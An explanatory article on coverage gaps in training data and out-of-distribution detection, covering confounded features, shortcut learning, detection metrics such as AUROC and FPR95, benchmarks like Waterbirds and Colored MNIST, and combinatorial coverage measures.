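# Gaps in training data coverage and the detection of out-of-distribution samples

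## What a coverage gap is and what counts as out-of-distribution

An image classifier learns to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, its training data. A coverage gap is a region or combination of feature values that occurs in use but is absent or very rare in those examples. *OoDAnalyzer* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes one from a project to explain neural networks, in which a classifier had to tell dogs from cats. Every dog in the training data was dark and every cat was light, and accuracy fell sharply on a test set with many white dogs and black cats. The team took several weeks to find the cause, and did so only after plotting the images by similarity and comparing the training and test sets side by side.

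Ordinary testing would not have revealed this bias, because a test set from the same source as the training data would have contained the same dark dogs and light cats, and the classifier would have passed. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) had already illustrated the problem with an invented example of black dogs and white and brown cats, then deliberately produced a similar bias from 25,000 cat and dog photographs. Chen and colleagues show that specialists can also introduce such a bias by accident. In both cases, colour is a confounded feature, meaning that it is associated with the class in the training data but does not define it.

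### Distributions, confidence and detectors

Formal definitions usually treat each labelled picture as a draw from a probability distribution. The training distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability that a training example is picture x with label y. The test distribution, Q(x, y), gives the corresponding probability for pictures encountered in use. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as in-distribution (ID) when P and Q are equal and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ.

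It compares whole collections, though, and in practice somebody has to decide whether a single picture is OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors, came closer to this by defining a new distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the reference distribution has practically none. White dogs meet that condition if the reference is a training distribution without white dogs. Chen and colleagues define an OOD sample more loosely and more usefully, as a test sample that the training data do not cover well.

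When a neural network classifies a picture, most of its layers turn the picture into an embedding, a vector of internal features. The final layer turns the embedding into one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the only classes are "cat" and "dog", with logits of 3 and 0, the probability of "cat" is e³ / (e³ + e⁰) = 20.1 / 21.1, or about 0.95. The largest probability is called the softmax confidence.

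A classifier's softmax confidence is less trustworthy than it looks. The probabilities always add up to one across the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these", and the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into near certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They also found that confidence tends to be lower on out-of-distribution samples than on correctly classified ones, so it is a crude but workable signal for detecting them.

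An OOD detector needs a score and a threshold. The OOD score is a number for each test sample, higher when the sample looks less covered by the training data, and the detector flags every sample whose score reaches the threshold. One minus the softmax confidence is about the simplest such score. Other scores work on the embedding and measure, for instance, how far it lies from the embeddings of the training samples. (Many papers turn the sign round, so that a high score means a familiar sample.)

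### An unseen combination, an unseen class, a change of style

Researchers use the word "out-of-distribution" for at least three situations, and a good classifier would behave differently in each.

The white dog is an unseen combination, meaning that its class and its feature value both occurred in training but never together. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines this situation precisely. Each picture has attributes, here species and colour. Every value of every attribute occurs in training, but some combinations do not, and the pictures within any one combination look the same in training and in use. The model should still predict correctly, because "dog" is on its list of labels and the picture shows a dog, so refusing to answer is at best a stopgap.

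How feasible that is depends on which combinations the training data contain. Mahajan and colleagues use the example of Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds, with waterbirds on land left out of training. If the attributes are written as zeros and ones, the missing group equals waterbird on water, minus landbird on water, plus landbird on land. Under an assumption about how attributes combine to produce a picture, they prove that a model can extrapolate only to groups that can be written as such sums, with weights adding up to one. Chen and colleagues' case is harder because the training data contain only two of the four groups, dark dogs and light cats. Species and colour always change together in these two groups, so no such sum gives a white dog, and the training data alone do not determine the answer.

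A leopard shown to a cat-dog classifier belongs to an unseen class. None of the labels fits, so the classifier should refuse to answer. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most work uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in this sense, to mean "out-of-label". An especially difficult case is the spurious OOD sample, which comes from an unseen class but has a feature that was correlated with a label in training, such as a boat on water shown to a bird classifier. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers on Waterbirds and then showed them scenes of land and water. On average, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the scenes with water as waterbirds.

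Images can also differ from the training data in quality or style, such as a blurred, badly lit or cartoon dog. The literature calls this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images changes while the correct label for each image stays the same. A white dog is also a covariate shift by that definition, which is one reason the categories overlap. A model should usually still predict the correct label for such images. *COOkeD* (2025) counts them as ID for this reason, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that treating them as OOD contradicts the basic aim of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data.

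Medicine can be an exception. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, count photographs of skin lesions that contain ink marks or colour charts as OOD, because these artefacts make the diagnosis less reliable and a detector could filter out the doubtful predictions. That seems reasonable where a refusal leads to a second look by a doctor and an error means a missed cancer. It would be a poor policy for slightly blurred photographs of pets. Much depends on whether the picture still contains enough evidence for its label.

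The boundaries also depend on what the labels mean. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a cat shown to a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. The cat belongs to an unseen class if the labels are "dog" and "vehicle", but if the classifier actually separates animals from vehicles, the cat is an unfamiliar animal and "animal" is correct. A leopard raises the same difficulty if "cat" is meant to include big cats. The paper also describes a competing usage, failure detection, in which a sample is OOD whenever the model gets it wrong. Under that usage, a misclassified white dog would stop being OOD once an improved model classified it correctly.

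This matters because modern detectors reacted more strongly to covariate shift than to unseen classes in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. A user who wants to flag an unseen class, such as leopards, may therefore get many cartoon dogs, even though dogs are a class in the training data.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Lakkaraju and colleagues also distinguish errors by the model's confidence, following Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. A known unknown is a sample that the model gets wrong with low confidence, while an unknown unknown is one that it gets wrong with high confidence, like the white dog classified as a cat. Chen and colleagues apply both terms to OOD samples in particular.

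Confident errors do most of the harm because the usual safeguards depend on low confidence. Suppose a service sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a human reviewer. The reviewer will correct a white dog labelled "cat" at 60%, but will never see one labelled "cat" at 96%. Active learning, in which people label the model's lowest-confidence samples and then retrain it, has the same weakness. It selects ambiguous pictures and skips the white dogs that the model mislabels with high confidence, so the gap remains. The errors are also systematic, because white dogs lie close together in feature space and tend to be misclassified in the same way. The classifier will therefore work badly for a user with many white dogs, even if its average accuracy is good.

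Low confidence does not prove a gap. A light cat half hidden behind a sofa may be hard to classify even if the training data contain many light cats. Chen and colleagues call samples with low confidence and a low OOD score boundary samples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence-based detectors conflate uncertainty about which label is right with uncertainty about whether the sample is in-distribution. They tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID pictures, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of the OOD pictures on average.

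### AUROC, FPR95 and the threshold

That last figure is an FPR95, one of the two standard measures of a detector. Both are easy to compute by hand for the ten invented pictures below. The classifier was trained on dark dogs and light cats, and the OOD score is one minus its confidence.

| Picture | Kind | Prediction | Confidence | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark dog | ID | dog | 0.98 | 0.02 |
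| Light cat | ID | cat | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| White dog | OOD | cat | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Dark dog | ID | dog | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Light cat | ID | cat | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Black cat | OOD | dog | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Dark dog | ID | dog | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Leopard | OOD | cat | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Light cat, half hidden | ID | cat | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| White dog, face close up | OOD | cat | 0.65 | 0.35 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD sample gets a higher OOD score than a random ID sample. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Four OOD and six ID pictures make 24 pairs. The first white dog scores higher than two ID pictures, the black cat higher than four, the leopard higher than five and the second white dog higher than all six. The OOD picture therefore scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.71. This value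 combines different problems, since the AUROC is 0.83 for the leopard alone and 0.67 for the three unseen combinations.

FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% true positives) is the share of OOD samples that the detector accepts as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID samples. Lower is better. The detector has to accept all six ID pictures here, because five out of six is only 83%. That puts the threshold just above 0.30, the half-hidden cat's score. Three of the four OOD pictures fall below it, so FPR95 is 75%. If the cat had scored 0.15, the threshold could have dropped below the leopard's score and FPR95 would have been 50%, while AUROC would only have risen from 0.71 to 0.75.

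Papers define FPR95 in two ways, so published figures may not be comparable. The definition above matches the one in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), where ID is the "positive" class. Zhang and colleagues make OOD the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID samples flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD samples. In the ten-picture example, the detector has to flag every picture scoring 0.04 or higher to catch all four OOD pictures. That includes four of the six ID pictures, so its FPR95 is 67% instead of 75%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both definitions in the literature, and some papers that did not specify which they used. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

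AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a detector in use needs one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that the threshold must not be chosen using the OOD samples in the final test, since nobody knows in advance what inputs a detector will meet. It should be set using ID data or a separate set of OOD samples, and then stay fixed. They tried this with ODIN, a detector based on softmax confidence, and a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3% of the pictures from one OOD dataset (Tiny ImageNet), 11.4% from another (LSUN), and 50.9% from a set of photographed house numbers.

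## Why a classifier trained on confounded features fails on unseen combinations

If a classifier is trained only on dark dogs and light cats, the data do not determine how it should label a white dog, because sorting by species and sorting by coat colour fit the data equally well. More pictures of the same kind would not help, because they would also fit both rules. Nothing in the data makes species the right answer. If someone had sorted the same photographs by coat colour, the two groups would have been identical, and the colour rule would have been correct.

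More than one rule fits the training data, so the classifier's answer for a white dog depends on which one the learning method tends to produce. Researchers call this tendency an inductive bias. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a confounded feature and works only while the correlation holds. Ordinary training often produces shortcuts, and a classifier with two features is enough to show why.

### A classifier small enough to compute by hand

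Suppose the class y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and each picture is reduced to two numbers, colour and shape. In training, colour is always 3y and shape is always y, so every dog is at the point (3, 1) and every cat at (−3, −1). Colour has the larger value because it is the stronger signal, since the coat covers much more of the picture than the ears and muzzle do. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It predicts "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if negative. The margin is y times the score, so it is positive for a correct prediction and grows as the score of that prediction moves further from zero.

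Many weights separate these two classes. The pair (0, 1) uses only shape, the pair (1/3, 0) uses only colour, and both give every training picture a margin of 1. A standard choice is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. It uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every training picture a margin of at least 1. Here that requires 3 × (colour weight) + (shape weight) ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is (0.3, 0.1). Its sum of squares is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for colour alone and 1 for shape alone. Colour gets most of the weight because each unit of colour weight adds three times as much margin as a unit of shape weight.

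A white dog has the features (−3, 1). Its score is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so the classifier labels it a cat. The classifier does use shape, but colour's contribution of −0.9 outweighs shape's 0.1. Any sample with reversed colour, (−3y, y), scores −0.8y, which has the wrong sign and 80% of the normal margin. Comparing the white dog with its nearest training example would also fail, because the dog lies 2 units from the cats at (−3, −1) and 6 units from the dogs at (3, 1).

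Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, leads to the same result. It changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the error on the training data. For both dogs and cats in that data, y times the features is (3, 1), so every step from a start at zero adds some multiple of (3, 1), and the weights stay in a ratio of three to one. Longer training only makes both weights larger. If training continues until normal pictures have a margin of 5, the white dog scores −4. The two-class version of softmax turns these scores into 99.3% confidence for the normal pictures and 98.2% confidence that the white dog is a cat, which makes this error an unknown unknown.

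Whether the classifier fails depends on the relative strength of the two features. If colour were y and shape were 3y, the weights would be (0.1, 0.3) and the white dog would be classified correctly, with a score of +0.8. If colour is a times as strong as shape, a sample with reversed colour gets a margin of (1 − a²)/(1 + a²), which is −0.6 for a = 2, zero for a = 1 and positive for a < 1. In a neural network, the relevant strengths are those in the embedding, which are learned rather than set by hand.

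A confounded feature can also be strong because it occurs in many places at once. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, added a second layer of pixels to pictures of handwritten digits. Each added pixel agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time, so it predicted the label poorly by itself, but the sum of hundreds of them almost always identified the class. When every added pixel disagreed with the label at test time, the network's accuracy fell to zero. They also proved, for a simplified linear version, that the weight on such cues relative to the true feature grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of cues.

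### Why a few exceptions do not remove the shortcut

If the training data also includes one white dog at (−3, 1) and one black cat at (3, −1), the colour rule no longer fits. The weights must now also satisfy −3 × (colour weight) + (shape weight) ≥ 1, and adding this condition to the first shows that the shape weight must be at least 1. The smallest solution is (0, 1), which ignores colour. One exception of each kind is enough to produce this result, even if the rest of the data consists of thousands of dark dogs and light cats.

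Nagarajan and colleagues set out to explain why real classifiers use confounded features. Earlier explanations depended on either the true feature being an unreliable predictor of the class or the confounded feature being simpler to learn. To exclude both possibilities, the researchers studied tasks in which a simple linear rule on the true feature classifies every example correctly and the confounded feature does not perfectly predict the class. Classifiers still used the confounded feature, and the researchers traced this to two imbalances in the training data, a geometric skew and a statistical skew.

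Geometric skew arises because some dogs are harder to recognise than others. Suppose that a dog photographed from behind has a shape value of only 0.2. Thousands of dark dogs will include some like that, but the two or three white dogs in the training set may all be clear pictures with a shape value of 1. (The cats mirror the dogs.) A classifier that uses shape alone needs a weight of 5 to give the dog photographed from behind a score of 1. If dark dogs have a colour value of 3 and white dogs −3, a classifier can instead use a colour weight of about 0.22 and a shape weight of about 1.67. The dark dog from behind then scores 0.67 + 0.33 = 1, and the clear white dog scores −0.67 + 1.67 = 1. Using both features reduces the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of squares) from 5 to 1.68.

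This classifier gets every training picture right, including the exceptions. But it gives a white dog photographed from behind a score of −0.67 + 0.33 = −0.33 and labels it "cat", whereas the shape-only classifier would have been correct. In effect, it uses colour to classify the difficult pictures in the majority and gives shape just enough weight to classify the few easy exceptions correctly.

The argument requires that fitting more examples through the true feature takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues found that this holds for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their guess at the reason is that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples. Let colour be +1 or −1, and let r be the length of the weights needed to fit the exceptions by shape alone, divided by the length needed to fit all the data by shape alone. Their theorem shows that, ignoring small correction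 terms, the colour weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, the colour weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the colour of a picture with a margin of 1 lowers the margin by at least 1.6, to −0.6 or below. If r is 0.9, the colour weight is at most 0.11 and the same reversal does little harm.

Statistical skew can arise even when no picture is difficult to classify. If 95% of the examples at the earlier four points (±3, ±1) belong to the two majority groups, the maximum-margin classifier still ignores colour, but gradient descent approaches it only gradually. At the start, all examples have about the same error, so the first step follows the average of the label y times the features. The colour part of that average is (0.95 − 0.05) × 3 = 2.7 and the shape part is 1. The classifier therefore starts out relying mainly on colour, and later steps have to reduce that reliance. The misclassified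 white dogs and black cats push the colour weight back down, but the steps shrink as the errors shrink.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the contribution of colour, relative to that of shape, falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving it therefore requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger. After any practical length of training, the classifier will still rely partly on colour.

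### Experiments on the two skews

The two skews normally occur together, so Nagarajan and colleagues had to separate them. They made a version of each picture for every possible value of the confounded feature, so that the feature carried no information about the class. They then duplicated the pictures in which the feature matched the class until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates do not change how difficult the data are to fit, so only the statistical skew remained. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the confounded feature, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, even the network trained on the balanced data was not completely robust, so the two skews probably do not fully explain why neural networks fail.

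They found the same problem outside image classification, in a dataset that relates people's habits and body measurements to obesity. On the original data, a linear classifier got every test case right and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. They then drew a biased training set in which public transport matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. A classifier trained on this set was 99.5% accurate on test cases that followed the pattern and 57.2% on those that broke it. The other features had been enough for perfect accuracy, so a lack of information can't explain the failure.

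Another of their experiments suggests that a coverage gap can reduce accuracy even without a confounded feature. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green regardless of species, but only about 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were green. Accuracy dropped by 20 percentage points or more on a test set of green pictures. They attribute this to the fact that a network can identify the animal from the difference between the blue and green channels, which changes sign when the tint changes. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were green. An audit that only checked for correlations between colour and class would not have detected this problem.

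### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which proposed a training method meant to discard unstable cues, introduced Colored MNIST, a dataset that makes this failure easy to measure. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A random quarter of the labels are flipped, so a classifier that recognises every digit correctly can reach only 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and its colour matches the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other. In the test set, colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

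Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test set, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. A rule that used only colour would have scored 85% and 10%, so the network had learned something close to that rule. The same kind of network scored 73.0% on the test set when trained on greyscale versions of the images. However, the wrong labels make Colored MNIST a special case. Because of them, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so it was reasonable for a classifier to rely on colour. A dog's shape, by contrast, is normally enough to identify it as a dog.

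In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lakes) or forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

The usual measure for such data is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and confounded feature where the model does worst. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average is so much higher because they weighted each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so getting every one of them wrong would lower a classifier's average accuracy by little more than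 one percentage point.

The network also classified every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. High training accuracy on the exceptions is therefore no evidence that the network has stopped using the shortcut, as expected from the calculation with the dog photographed from behind. Stopping after a single pass through the data gave a worst-group accuracy of only 6.7%. This fits the account of statistical skew, in which the network learns the shortcut first and further training removes it slowly. A strong penalty on large weights also lowered worst-group accuracy, to 21.3%, because the network no longer fitted most of the exceptions even in training.

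The exact figures are uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) later reported a worst-group accuracy of 70.65% for ordinary training, with a spread of more than three points between runs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports that three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds. If a classifier correctly identifies one of them as a landbird on a land background, the answer counts as an error in the rarest group, so the published numbers probably overstate the failure somewhat.

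The same failure occurs in photographs without pasted backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures show blond men. Its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

### Vision-language models

These networks learned from thousands of pictures, whereas a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, learns from enormous collections of images and text. The training data of most leading models are not public, so outsiders usually cannot check whether they include enough white dogs, and enough waterbirds on land, for the problem to disappear.

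In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to find out-of-distribution (OOD) samples. Both models score how well a text matches an image. The researchers took ordinary photographs and street scenes and scored the names of objects known to be in each one. If an object scored low, or the name of something else scored higher, they counted that image and object as an OOD pair. Pairs that both models flagged formed a hard set, and pairs that only one flagged formed an easier set. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items that ask whether a picture contains, or does not contain, a certain object, so random guessing scores 50%.

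All ten models tested did much worse on the flagged pairs. GPT-4o scored 91.95% on ID pairs, 73.37% on the easier OOD set and 65.13% on the hard set. Google's Gemini went from 91.12% to 71.78% and 63.54%. Asking the models to work step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.45% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ID pairs to 78.13%.

This is weaker evidence about confounded features than the size of the drop suggests. The selection picks out objects that are marginal to the scene or have an unusual form, and a half-hidden bicycle at the edge of a street may be hard to find however many bicycles the training data contained. Lin, Bai and colleagues estimate that the kind of material flagged overlaps very little with the training data of open models, but low overlap does not show that a model used a shortcut. One of the ten models, LLaVA-NeXT, also processes images with a version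 of CLIP, so the selection partly targeted that model's weaknesses. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores give little indication of how large the drop is in the newest ones.

A second benchmark, from *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026), tests unfamiliar combinations more directly, using generated pictures that contradict common associations, such as a black banana, a purple lion or a boat in a bathroom. Five people checked the pictures and removed questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, which left 4,698 multiple-choice questions with five options each. The best closed model scored about 60%. Human participants scored 96.04%, which rules out the explanation that the pictures are illegible. The questions also cover counting and spatial relations, which models may also get wrong in ordinary pictures, so broken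 associations are unlikely to explain the whole 36-point gap. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that training on more data has solved the problem.

### Sound recordings

Audio allows a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can add a background to a sound without changing the sound. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed recordings of events, such as coughing or pig sounds, with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner or church bells. They set the background 8 decibels below the event, which is typical of everyday noise, and kept 16,378 of about 50,000 mixtures after listeners checked them.

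Their tests use few-shot classification, in which a system gets one or five labelled clips of each new class and must then classify other clips. In the ID condition, these other clips have the same backgrounds as the labelled clips of their class. In the OOD condition, the backgrounds change and may match those of a different class. For example, if the labelled cough clips have a vacuum cleaner in the background and the labelled pig clips have church bells, a cough with church bells is an unseen combination, like a white dog.

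With five labelled clips per class, every method lost accuracy in the OOD condition. The table gives results for four classification methods built on four large pretrained audio models. Each cell shows ID accuracy followed by OOD accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | CLAP | AudioMAE | AST | Qwen2-Audio-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 95.3 / 87.0 | 93.1 / 80.0 | 95.9 / 87.4 | 94.7 / 85.0 |
| Baseline++ | 95.3 / 86.6 | 94.4 / 82.1 | 96.4 / 87.3 | 94.9 / 84.5 |
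| Hela-VFA | 94.8 / 81.2 | 93.6 / 75.0 | 93.7 / 76.5 | 94.7 / 80.1 |
| Proto-LP | 97.4 / 95.7 | 97.5 / 95.1 | 97.6 / 95.1 | 98.2 / 96.7 |

ProtoNet averages the embeddings of the labelled clips in each class and assigns a new clip to the class with the nearest average. With a small four-layer network, swapping the background lowered its accuracy by 10.8 points, from 71.9% to 61.2%. With Qwen2-Audio, which has seven billion parameters, accuracy was far higher in both conditions but fell by almost as much, 9.7 points.

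Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested clips with no background. Accuracy on these clips was higher than with swapped backgrounds but lower than with matching ones. This control makes the case for a shortcut convincing. If unfamiliar noise merely made the sounds harder to hear, accuracy with no background should have been at least as high as with a matching one.

The losses were usually smaller with one labelled clip per class than with five. Three methods on the small network did better with swapped backgrounds, but by at most 1.6 points, which is within the variation between runs. The team suggests that losses may be larger with five clips because additional examples with the same backgrounds reinforce the association. Similarly, in the dogs and cats example, adding more dark dogs only reinforces the colour rule.

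Proto-LP lost only 1.5 to 2.6 points on the large models. Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain such differences by arguing that a background mostly changes the length of an embedding, not its direction, so methods that ignore length should be robust. Their own results only partly fit this explanation. Baseline++ ignores length, yet it lost 8.7 to 12.2 points on the large models, about as much as ProtoNet. Unlike both, Proto-LP classifies all the new clips together and uses the similarities among them, which may explain more of its advantage. If so, a system that has to classify one recording at a time could not benefit in the same way.

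## Measuring which feature combinations the training data lack

Most of the failures in the previous section began with training data in which some combination of features was missing or rare. Anyone can find these combinations without a model by counting the rows for each combination of values in a table with one row per training picture and one column per attribute, such as species and colour. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify gaps in their data. The original text applies this requirement from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 for most such systems.

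### Combinatorial coverage

The basic measure comes from software testing. Most software faults involve only a few settings at once, so engineers try to run a program on every small combination of settings. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply the idea to datasets. Each attribute is a factor with a finite list of values, and the class label counts as a factor too. A t-way combination fixes the values of t factors, so "light" is a one-way combination and "light dog" is a two-way combination, or pair. If Uᵗ is the set of valid t-way combinations and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in a dataset D, the combinatorial coverage of D is

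CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of elements in".

If the training data contain only dark dogs and light cats, all four single values (dog, cat, dark, light) occur, so CC¹ = 4/4 = 1. Only two of the four pairs occur, so CC² = 2/4 = 0.5. Someone who checked one feature at a time would not notice that light dogs and dark cats are missing.

Checking pairs can also miss gaps. Suppose the factors are animal, shade and place, and the training pictures show dark dogs indoors, light dogs outdoors, dark cats outdoors and light cats indoors. All 12 pairs of values occur, but four of the eight triples do not, including light dogs indoors. Checking larger combinations finds more gaps, but the list of missing combinations soon gets too long to act on. Twenty factors with five values each have 100 single values, 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples, and no realistic dataset will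 contain all the triples.

Many valid combinations also never come up in use. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, therefore proposed a measure that compares two datasets with each other. If S is the training set and T is a test set, or a sample of pictures from actual use, the set difference combinatorial coverage is

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

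The numerator counts the combinations that appear in T but not in S. Despite the name, a high value is bad. A value of 0 means that every test combination occurs in training, and 1 means that none does. If the test set contains all four pairs of species and colour, the training set lacks two of them, so the set difference is 2/4 = 0.5. For single values it is 0/4 = 0. The order of the sets matters. SDCC²(S, T) is 0 because both training pairs occur in the test set.

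Each combination counts once, however many pictures show it. The result is 0.5 whether half the test pictures show white dogs and black cats or only two in 10,000 do. The share of test pictures that show a combination missing from the training data is therefore worth reporting too.

### How well coverage predicts errors

In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Virginia Tech describe two sets of satellite images, the larger of which was worse for training. The sets contain 21,151 and 10,849 images, and a model has to decide whether an image contains an aircraft. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, while a model trained on the smaller set did equally well on both. The researchers write that set difference coverage could have predicted this, but they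 offer that explanation after the fact, and their summary gives no coverage values.

Cody and colleagues ran a more systematic test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, its average brightness (sorted into four bins), and its region on a two-dimensional map. To make the map, they compressed each image with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a short code, then reduced the codes to two dimensions and divided the result into 25 squares. Four factors give six pairs of values per image, and an image counts as covered if all six occur among the upright digits.

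| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from test set | Test pairs missing from training set | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 75° | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
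| 90° | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Accuracy falls steadily as the test set lacks more of the pairs found in the training set, and Cody and colleagues take this as evidence that coverage correlates with error. But an audit needs the reverse measure, the share of test pairs that the training set lacks, which barely changes. It is 0.07 at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, where accuracy is 95%, 27% and 20%, respectively. The correlation also depended on including the autoencoder regions. Without those regions, there was no correlation, because rotation barely changes the other three factors.

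The comparison of individual images is more convincing because it holds the rotation fixed. At 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of covered images correctly and 18% of uncovered ones. Cody and colleagues also checked whether the uncovered images came from difficult regions of the map, by counting every image in such a region as uncovered. The difference at 45 degrees then shrank, with 55% of covered images and 39% of uncovered ones classified correctly, and at 75 and 90 degrees it reversed. So the particular combination carried information beyond that of the region alone.

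They also compared two training sets, one with digits rotated by 15 degrees and one with rotations of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. The test images were rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The wider training set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000, but the set difference only fell from 0.078 to 0.070, because it counts distinct combinations rather than images. Accuracy on covered images rose from 75% to 85%. Some of that gain is to be expected, because one of the two networks had trained on digits rotated by 30 degrees.

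Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, looked for the same link in six small datasets on subjects such as wine, rice grains and breast cancer. Metric learning transforms the features so that samples of different classes lie further apart. For each classifier, they computed the share of training combinations missing from the test samples it classified correctly, and the same share for those it got wrong. They took a larger difference to mean a better ability to anticipate errors. Across 18 pairings of a dataset with a value of t, metric learning increased the difference in 10, made no significant change in 5 and reduced it in 3, all on the rice data. These counts use the best of three metric learning methods for each pairing, which makes the result look better.

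A more serious problem is that a small set of samples lacks more combinations than a large one. On the rice data, a decision tree was 92% accurate, so a test set of 762 samples splits into about 700 right and 60 wrong. The 60 would lack more of the training combinations than the 700 even if the errors were random. Cody and Freeman found that the difference grows with accuracy, as would be expected from the effect of set size, and they describe no correction for set size. Their study is therefore weak evidence that coverage can be used to predict errors.

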